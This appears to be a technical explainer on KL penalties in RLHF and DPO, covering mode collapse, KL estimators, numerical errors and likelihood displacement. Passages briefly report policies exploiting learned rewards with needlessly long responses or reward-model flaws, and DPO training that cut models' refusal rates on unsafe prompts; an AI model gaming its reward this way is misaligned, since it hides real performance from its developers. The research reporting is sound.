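Dymetman works this out for pass-or-fail rewards, the usual kind in RLVR. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model: the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Of all the policies that always pass, this one is closest to the reference model in KL divergence. The distance is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if the reference model passes half the time, and 2.30 nats if it passes 10% of the time.

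The same β can also lead to quite different pass rates for different models. A model that starts with a 10% pass rate needs a β of 0.23 to reach an optimum that passes 90% of the time, while one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. At a β of 0.45, the weaker model's optimum passes only half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate, estimating the reference model's pass rate on a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two.

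### Does the objective itself reduce diversity?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that KL-regularized reinforcement learning commonly leads to mode collapse, in which a model loses all but one or a few modes. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one type of good answer. A flexible model can match a target distribution with several peaks using either reverse or forward KL, so variety depends on whether the target has several peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings it doesn't. Researchers often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", which suggests that a forward KL penalty would preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting distributions that are too simple, such as a single bell curve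 fitted to data with two peaks.

Their argument rests on the ratio between any two responses in the optimum:

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the reference model gives two responses equally often, the reward difference divided by β determines the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy. At a β of 0.001, which is a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely. The optimal policy still gives every response some probability, from which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

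If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. A rare correct answer therefore stays rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they define a diverse optimum as one where every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, the reference model wasn't diverse either. With equal rewards, the objective preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers but adds none. The optimum removes variety only when rewards are unequal and β is small.

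When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In the three-response example, the fair response is more likely than the good one when β is above 0.62 and less likely when β is below 0.62. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same formula to predict a switch at β = 0.132 in a small simulation, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

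A forward KL penalty has a different optimum, β ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It also preserves the probability ratio between equally rewarded responses. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.087, 0.062 and 0.851. The poor response keeps far more probability than under reverse KL, but the good one still has most of it.

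### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that the optimum has the shape they want. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA takes the responses that score above some threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z. It then gives each response above the threshold a new reward:

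r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ln ref(z) − ln ref(y)]

For responses above the threshold, MARA sets higher rewards for those that were less likely under the reference model, by exactly enough to make them all equally probable in the optimum. Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the three-response example, with a threshold of 1 and a β of 0.25, the fair response is the anchor, and the good response's reward becomes 1.40. The optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.025, 0.4875 and 0.4875. This policy is more varied, but its mean reward on the original scale is 1.46 instead of 1.91, because MARA treats all responses above the threshold as equally good.

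In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B was prompted to output either 1 or 2 at random, and any correctly formatted answer earned a reward. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Many MARA runs produced both about equally often and still learned the format.

In the second test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with a learned reward model. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that score each response against others to the same prompt. The held-out reward comes from a different reward model, and the last column is an estimate of how many meaningfully different answers a model gave.

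| | Training reward | Held-out reward | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did best on held-out reward and variety in wording. The evidence for more distinct answers is weaker. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version is clearly ahead of RLOO, and only by about two standard errors. Every trained model scored below the untrained one on variety in meaning, and MARA didn't help.

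The third test used models that generate candidate drug molecules. MARA found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules in all four comparisons, and the improvement was statistically significant in two of them. It did not find more kinds of molecular structure, and in one comparison it found fewer.

Using MARA with a learned reward also carries a risk. Above the threshold, the new reward cancels the part of the penalty that favours text the reference model finds likely, so only the entropy bonus remains. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to strange text, the penalty no longer discourages that text. A checker that verifies answers exactly is a safer source of rewards for this method.

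*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, but to a different part of it, the maximisation of average reward. It argues that the KL penalty only counteracts the resulting pressure to collapse, which is why β needs such careful tuning. Its solution divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near its reference.

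### Why training can collapse further than the optimum

The result with 1s and 2s doesn't quite fit GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the reference model's mixture of the two. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, to which the reference model gave a higher probability, but the optimum can't explain why the rest settled on 2.

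*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. An ideal update preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, but real updates use small random samples. Suppose a policy uses two wordings equally often, and random sampling shifts the split to 60/40, with either wording equally likely to gain. The average probability of each wording is unchanged, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way, and the next update starts from the new split. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of noise lowers expected entropy even when every response gets the same reward.

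Theory predicts that training with a reward of −1 for every response lowers entropy on average, even though it pushes down common responses most often. The predicted fall comes from rare but large drops, which have also been observed in experiments. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's probability ratios, but only weakly when its coefficient β is small. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty that applies only to the relative probabilities of correct responses, so it doesn't resist moving probability from wrong responses to correct ones.

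Dymetman shows that collapse can also happen when the network can't represent the optimum. In a toy model with three possible tokens, a three-token sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it had no general way to match the last token to the first. With a β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With a β of 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six valid sequences with a different middle token.

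A policy with the same restriction could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by passing less often, and at a small β the pass rate outweighs everything else. Removing the restriction didn't fully solve the problem, since training from the reference model still collapsed when β was small. This toy model shows how the collapse can happen, but large language models are much more flexible, so it can't show how much of their collapse has this cause.

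### Adaptive and fixed values of beta

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they chose a target KL instead and adjusted β during training to reach it:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL is 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. The limit keeps a noisy measurement from changing β abruptly, but it also slows large corrections, since doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. For summarisation, the same researchers used fixed β values of 0.1 and 0.03.

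Practitioners later moved towards a fixed β or no penalty. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that the widely used training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller and that another codebase, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

A fixed β is simpler than the controller, and another good reason to prefer it is that it doesn't push the policy toward a KL target. When the policy is below its target, the controller lowers β until the policy drifts further, even if the extra drift brings almost no reward. With a fixed β, the objective doesn't favor further drift once the gain in reward is smaller than the increase in the KL penalty.

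A KL target also has to suit the response length. A target of 6 nats allows an average of 0.25 nats per token over Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations, but only 0.003 over a 2,000-token answer. Lambert adds that verifiable rewards are harder to over-optimise than learned ones, which makes precise control of the KL less important.

### Limits on each update

The KL penalty measures drift from a fixed reference model. Most RLHF algorithms also limit how far the policy can move in one update, measured from a different starting point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, generates a batch of responses and then compares each token's new probability with its probability when the batch was generated. If a token did better than expected and its probability has already risen by a set amount, often 20%, a rule called clipping stops PPO from rewarding any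 further increase on that batch.

The next batch comes from the updated policy, which becomes the new baseline for comparison. A token whose probability starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.2 in each of 20 rounds ends at 38%. Clipping therefore limits the speed of drift but not the total distance. It also has no fixed optimum of the kind derived above, so the Bayesian interpretation doesn't apply to it.

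In practice, slow updates and early stopping can keep a policy close to its reference even without a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL but did not raise the true reward.

PPO's ratio is a poor measure of change for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, it has tripled, although it has moved by only 0.0002. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 is a change of 0.15 but stays within PPO's 20% limit. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which Lambert describes in the same lecture, estimates how much probability has moved and ignores tokens where the shift is too large.

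Lambert says that current work on regularisation focuses on limits of this kind. Agents that use tools can take more than 20 turns on one task, and the policy may change before a response is finished. The generation software can also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. In such systems, training tends to break down because the policy has drifted from the model that produced its data, and a penalty tied to the original reference model doesn't directly address that.

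He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two limits increasingly conflict. As the policy moves away from the reference model, fewer policies are close to both the reference and the current policy. They replace the separate limits with one blended penalty:

β [α KL(π || ref) + (1 − α) KL(π || current)]

This is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a mixture of the two models, proportional to ref^α × current^(1−α). The mixture moves as the policy improves. Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR) turns the objective into a form of SFT. The policy generates responses and trains on all of them. Responses that score above average get more weight, and responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model get less.

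When Qwen2-7B was the starting model, DAR's responses beat the original model's in 92.4% of comparisons on average, against 85.2% for GRPO, the best of the other methods. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness, the two methods were almost equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

If training with DAR's blended penalty settles down, the current and new policies are the same, so the second term disappears. This leaves an ordinary penalty towards the reference model with a coefficient of αβ. One of He and colleagues' tests used an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, which gives a coefficient of 0.005. DAR's long-run target is therefore the usual optimum with a weak reference penalty, and the second term mainly slows the approach to it.

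He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of KL, but for DAR they measure the blended KL. With an α of 0.1, that measure includes only a tenth of the distance from the reference model, so the comparison doesn't show that DAR stays closer to the reference than other methods. Some pull towards the reference was still necessary, because when they set α to zero, leaving only the limit on each update, the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end marker.

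## How are drift and the penalty measured in training?

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the reverse KL by sampling responses from the policy, computing each one's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The differences in log-probability are 0.223, −0.223 and 0.405, which sum to 0.405 nats for this response. A single response can have a negative total, but the average over many responses approaches the true reverse KL.

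A less noisy method computes the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position and sums it along a sampled response. The total is still an estimate, because it depends on which response was sampled. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, note that full-vocabulary calculations need too much GPU memory, so code normally uses only the sampled tokens. Lambert says that practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

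### Comparing KL figures

Two KL figures are comparable only if they use the same direction, reference model and prompts, and are both per token or both per response. The reference matters because some recipes periodically replace it with the current policy, which resets the measured KL to zero even though the model hasn't moved back toward the original reference. The prompts matter because fine-tuning usually changes responses most on prompts like those in training.

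A per-token average can also be computed in two ways. If a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response each have a log-ratio of 10 nats, dividing the total by all 1,100 tokens gives 0.018 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.055. The token count should include only tokens the policy generated, not the prompt or padding.

Software defaults can also change the reported KL. In PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, the standard KL function takes its arguments in the opposite order from the mathematical notation. With a policy of (0.5, 0.5) and a reference of (0.8, 0.2), passing the policy first gives the forward KL of 0.193, not the reverse KL of 0.223. By default, the function also divides by the number of possible outputs, which turns 0.193 into 0.096 in this example and makes the result 150,000 times too small with a vocabulary of 150,000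 tokens.

### Three estimators

The plain difference in log-probability is one of three common estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains why k2 is a good but biased estimator and how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. Let δ = ref(y)/π(y) for a response y sampled from the policy:

k1 = −ln δ

k2 = ½ (ln δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

For the same policy and reference, they give:

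| | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.6 | −0.470 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| Average under the policy | 1.0 | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.223 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL of 0.223, while k2 averages 0.265. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero under the policy, so it reduces noise without changing the average. k3 is also never negative, and here k1 would need about 55 times as many samples to match its precision.

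k3 is much less reliable when the policy has nearly abandoned something the reference model often does. Suppose the reference gives A and B equally often, but the policy gives B only once in a thousand responses. The true KL is 0.685 nats. k3 is 0.19 for A and 493 for B, so most of its average comes from a response that nine out of ten batches of 100 won't contain. Those batches report a KL of 0.19, while k1 reports 0.69. A k3 curve can therefore look reassuring just when a policy has collapsed.

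Liu and colleagues show the same problem with bell curves. They drew 10,000 samples from a narrow curve to estimate its KL from a wide one. The true value was 1.134. In four runs, the k1 estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135, and the k3 estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, meaning the direction in which to change the weights. The policy's probabilities affect an estimator's average both by appearing in the formula and by determining how often each response is sampled. Automatic differentiation can't differentiate through sampling, so it captures only the first effect. Differentiating an estimator can therefore give the wrong gradient even when the estimator's average is correct.

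The penalty's effect depends on whether the code puts it in the reward or in the loss. If it is in the reward, the code subtracts β times the estimator from each response's reward and treats the result as a fixed number. PPO typically does this with k1. If it is in the loss, the code adds the estimator as a separate term and differentiates it, as GRPO does with k3.

Liu and colleagues compare these options by writing every update in the same form, as a coefficient times the gradient of the sampled response's log-probability. For reverse KL, the correct coefficient is ln(π/ref), which is k1 itself. In the two-answer example, the coefficients are:

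| Penalty | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.470 | 0.916 | −0.347 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.470 | 0.916 | −0.347 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.600 | 0.600 | −0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.130 | 0.316 | −0.047 |

The last column is the slope of the penalty with respect to the network's score for A. When the slope is negative, reducing the penalty makes A more likely, which moves this policy back towards the reference.

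Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, no pull towards the reference model. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it disappears when the code differentiates k1. This leaves only the gradient of ln π, which averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one.

k2 is the biased estimator of the three, yet in the loss it has exactly the reverse-KL gradient. Differentiating half of a squared log-ratio gives the log-ratio times the gradient of ln π.

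k3 in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL. Its coefficient, 1 − ref/π, is close to the correct one only while the two models are close. If the policy has made a response 100 times as likely as the reference does, the coefficient is 0.99 instead of 4.6, so the penalty barely resists further increases. If the response has become 100 times less likely, the coefficient is −99 instead of −4.6, and one such sample can cause a very large update.

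k3 in the reward is the most harmful combination. The policy already gives A less often than the reference does, so k1 gives A a bonus. k3 is never negative, so it penalises A as well as B. The resulting gradient equals the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, and here the pull towards the reference is only about a seventh as strong as it should be. With the collapsed policy described earlier, the pull reverses. The rare answer B gets a penalty of 493β, so training makes it even rarer.

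The proof for k2 treats a whole response as one action, but training code usually applies the loss to each token. A token-level k2 loss accounts for the drift at each token but not for how an early token leads to more drift later. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for both, because each token's update also depends on the log-ratios of later tokens.

### What happened in training runs

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems with a pass-or-fail reward and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They made one update per batch, so every sample came from the current policy.

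With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at two of the four β values for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. With four updates per batch, every Qwen run with k1 in the loss collapsed.

The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward was more accurate. These are Qwen's scores at a β of 0.05, in per cent:

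| | Before training | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| MATH2 | 22.6 | 36.4 | 33.7 |
| College physics | 28.2 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| College chemistry | 25.0 | 43.1 | 37.3 |
| College biology | 39.8 | 64.7 | 52.5 |

Using k1 helped Qwen most on the science questions, which the training didn't cover. It helped Llama more on mathematics, with a relative gain of 16%, than on science, where the gain was 4%. A higher β lowered accuracy for both models.

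A further test suggests that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, because the two forward-KL terms cancel. At a β of 0.1, Qwen scored 59% on biology with k3 in both places, compared with 44% with k3 in the loss alone. Its MATH500 score rose from 59% to 60%.

Liu and colleagues got a different result with k2. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics prompts, again using only current samples. They give a β of 0.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter runs. These are average scores in per cent:

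| | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The k2 penalty kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made its rewards less variable, but the policy scored slightly lower on all four averages. Both penalties reduced accuracy by far more than the accuracy difference between k2 and k3. Staying closer to the reference doesn't help if the reference is poor at the task.

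Both studies found that k1 in the loss doesn't work as a penalty, but they differ on how much harm it does. Liu and colleagues' 1.5B run was almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. Their 7B run behaved similarly at first, then suddenly drifted much further from the reference, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Shah and colleagues saw more serious failures. This difference is plausible because the term adds only noise, and models and settings vary in how much noise they tolerate.

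The two studies' results also differ on whether the correct gradient improves accuracy. A larger β doesn't explain this, because Shah and colleagues report similar results at β values of 0.3 and 1. But they didn't test k2, and Liu and colleagues didn't test k1 in the reward, so the comparisons differ. Both groups also matched runs by β rather than measured drift, and the same β can impose penalties of different strength.

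GRPO makes this problem worse because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses but does not scale a penalty in the loss. If four of eight responses pass, the gap in reward between passing and failing grows from 1 to 2. If only one passes, it grows to about 3. The same β therefore penalizes drift less, relative to the reward, on prompts where few responses pass.

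### Samples from an older policy

All three estimators assume that the responses come from the current policy. But training often makes several updates on each batch, or generates responses with an older copy of the policy while the current one keeps learning.

Suppose the responses come from an older policy with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the current policy has (0.5, 0.5), and the reference also has (0.8, 0.2). Then k1 averages −0.193 and k3 averages 0.167, although the true reverse KL is 0.223. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on such samples is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another causes the same mismatch.

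The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each response by its current probability divided by its old one. A gets a weight of 0.625 and B a weight of 2.5, which brings k1's average back to 0.223. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO automatically applies this kind of weight when the penalty is in the reward, but code that puts the penalty in the loss usually omits it. They fix this by converting the loss into its equivalent coefficient, then applying the same weights and clipping as for the reward.

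Reweighting old samples doesn't remove all the bias, because most code weights each token separately to limit noise, while the correct weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' weights. Shah and colleagues note that with token-level weights, all four of their combinations, including k1 in the reward, have biased gradients on old samples.

Even a weak, slightly biased penalty can be useful when the training data is old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles with an asynchrony level of 10, so the policy could be about ten updates ahead of the copy generating its data. The same two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, still worked best. With a β of just 0.005, both kept training stable, while runs with no penalty or either of the other combinations became unstable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4% on MATH500 with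 k1 in the reward and 63.7% with k3 in the loss.

### Clipping the log-ratio

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate a batch's KL estimate, so some training code limits each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. This is separate from PPO's clipping of each update. A smaller τ makes the estimate less noisy but changes the quantity being estimated, which introduces a bias that more data doesn't remove. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses this trade-off.

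The bias can be large. In the two-answer example, a τ of 0.5 reduces B's log-ratio from 0.916 to 0.5 and leaves A's at −0.470, so the estimated KL falls from 0.223 to 0.015. Clipping also caps the penalty on any single response at βτ. With a β of 0.1 and a τ of 10, a response can lose at most one point of reward, so exploiting a reward model flaw that adds more than one point can still increase the net reward, however far the policy drifts.

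Tang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing τ. It sets the share of responses to clip at 2α, where

α = √[ln(4/p)/(2n)] + √[ln(4/p)/(2nK)]

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses per prompt, and p is the accepted chance that the error bound fails. With 512 prompts, eight responses each and a p of 0.05, the rule clips the most extreme 18% of log-ratios. With 100 times as many prompts, it clips 1.8%. The rule comes from worst-case bounds, so it may clip more than is necessary in practice, but it makes sense to loosen the limit as the sample grows.

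The same analysis suggests that sampling one response to each of many prompts gives a tighter bound than sampling many responses to a few prompts, if total sampling compute is fixed and every response takes the same amount.

### Rounding errors

Even a full KL calculation can be inaccurate when two distributions are nearly identical. If their probabilities differ by about one part in a thousand, the KL is around one part in a million, but the usual formula adds and subtracts much larger numbers to compute it. Rounding errors in those numbers can exceed the KL itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested PyTorch's KL functions on 8.5 million inputs. For simple distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, over 85% of results were wrong by at least 1% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷, and about 30% were negative at still smaller divergences.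 In 16-bit arithmetic, errors of at least 1% were similarly common when the true KL was near 10⁻³.

These errors can affect checks on small changes to language models. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two copies compressed to 8 bits. PyTorch's standard function, run in 16-bit arithmetic, understated the average KL by 19% for one copy and 4% for the other, and gave negative values for 30% and 12% of tokens. With its default averaging, it returned exactly zero for both. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, leaves the errors in the positive values. Yang and colleagues' fix computes the KL directly from the network's scores before rounding them to probabilities, and it matched the high-precision result for every token.

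The errors can also change a model that should stay the same. Yang and colleagues trained an exact copy of the same Qwen model to match the original, so the KL and its gradient should both have been zero. After 320 steps with the standard loss, the copy's most likely token differed from the original's at 13% of positions, while training with the repaired calculation changed none of the weights.

Ordinary RL fine-tuning seems much less vulnerable to rounding error, because once two models have diverged, the real gradient is much larger than the error. With log-probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, the averages of k1 and k3 were accurate to within 0.001% for true KLs between 0.001 and 0.014. When Yang and colleagues trained small adapters with a KL penalty towards the base model, the repaired calculation made no consistent difference.

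Differences between generation and training software are a separate source of error. Generation software stores earlier calculations to save time, while training software usually processes the whole text at once. Yang and colleagues ran the same weights both ways in the 16-bit format BF16 and measured a KL of about 0.0011 nats per token between them, with the most likely token differing at 1.9% of positions. At that rate, a 2,000-token response would show about 2 nats of drift in a model that hadn't changed. Running the reference model through both systems before training gives a baseline for the KL caused by the software mismatch alone.

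## What limits drift in direct preference optimisation?

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but it usually trains on a fixed set of response pairs without generating new responses. Training therefore doesn't measure how the policy's probabilities have changed for responses outside that set.

### From the penalised optimum to a loss

The best policy for the KL-penalised objective is π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward:

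r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/ref(y)] + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so it is impractical to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.

Let w be the preferred response and l the rejected one, and let Δ(y) = ln [π(y)/ref(y)] be a response's log-ratio. DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and makes the recorded preferences as probable as it can by minimising

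loss = −ln σ(β [Δ(w) − Δ(l)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The policy now doubles as a reward model, with βΔ(y) as its "implicit reward". If the data were unlimited and covered every response, the policy with the lowest loss would be the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly integrated through the reference model, which is a fair description of the derivation. In the loss, however, β and the reference model act only through the log-ratios of the two responses in each training pair, and no term measures KL on fresh samples. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses.

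### Same loss, different drift

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-ratio to −2 and the rejected one's to −5. At a β of 0.1, the loss drops to 0.554, although the preferred response is 0.135 times as likely as before. A policy with log-ratios of 2 and −1 has the same loss, but its preferred response is 7.4 times as likely as before.

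The probability lost by the pair goes to other responses. Suppose the two responses each had a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and now have 0.027 and 0.001, leaving 0.972 for all other responses. If those responses keep their original proportions, the reverse KL is 0.41 nats. If the entire 0.972 goes to one response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference model, the reverse KL is 13.3 nats. The DPO loss on the pair is 0.554 in both cases.

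β still affects drift, but indirectly. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength that shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows. At a β of 0.1, the push falls to a tenth of its initial strength when the gap reaches 29 nats. At a β of 0.5, this happens at 6 nats. The shrinking weight matters in practice, because when Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate.

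Much of the gap can come from the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving its probability towards zero lowers the loss whatever happens to the preferred response. A preferred response that starts at a probability of 0.2 can gain at most 1.6 nats of log-probability, because its probability can't exceed 1. The rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit, and reducing its probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the gap by 2.3 nats while shifting less than 1% of the total probability.

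*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the preferred and rejected responses could both become less likely during training, while probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely. The model was a 410-million-parameter Pythia trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier explanations relied on long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity, so the team tested a case with none of these complications. After brief SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

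| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" may end up answering "Yes", which is the opposite of the preferred answer.

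The cause is how a network scores tokens. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the network's internal state. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the preferred token is "No", with vector (1, −1), the rejected token is "Never", with vector (1, −2), and a third token, "Yes", has vector (1, 1). The update direction is (0, 1), because the first components of "No" and "Never" cancel. One step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains most. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which pushes the score of "No" back up, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

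For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The likelihood of preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also links the fall to similar pairs, and finds that the preferred response's log-probability can rise slowly before it declines.

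*Unintentional Unalignment* shows that this can make chat models less safe. The researchers took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, and trained the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs were very similar. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The data didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

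One remedy is to filter the data and keep the loss unchanged. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. DPO on responses collected from a varied set of other models also avoided the problem, which suggests that how distinct the pairs are matters more than how many there are.

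Preferred responses can become less likely without the model being damaged. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that the reference model has usually had SFT on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its output. Averaged over the reference model's output, the log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities equals minus the forward KL, so it can't be positive. Any policy that moves away from such a reference must therefore make the preferred responses less likely on average. In their experiments, win rates first improved as this happened and then declined. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, given how well DPO works there. To tell whether displacement was harmful, a developer has to look at the responses that became more likely.

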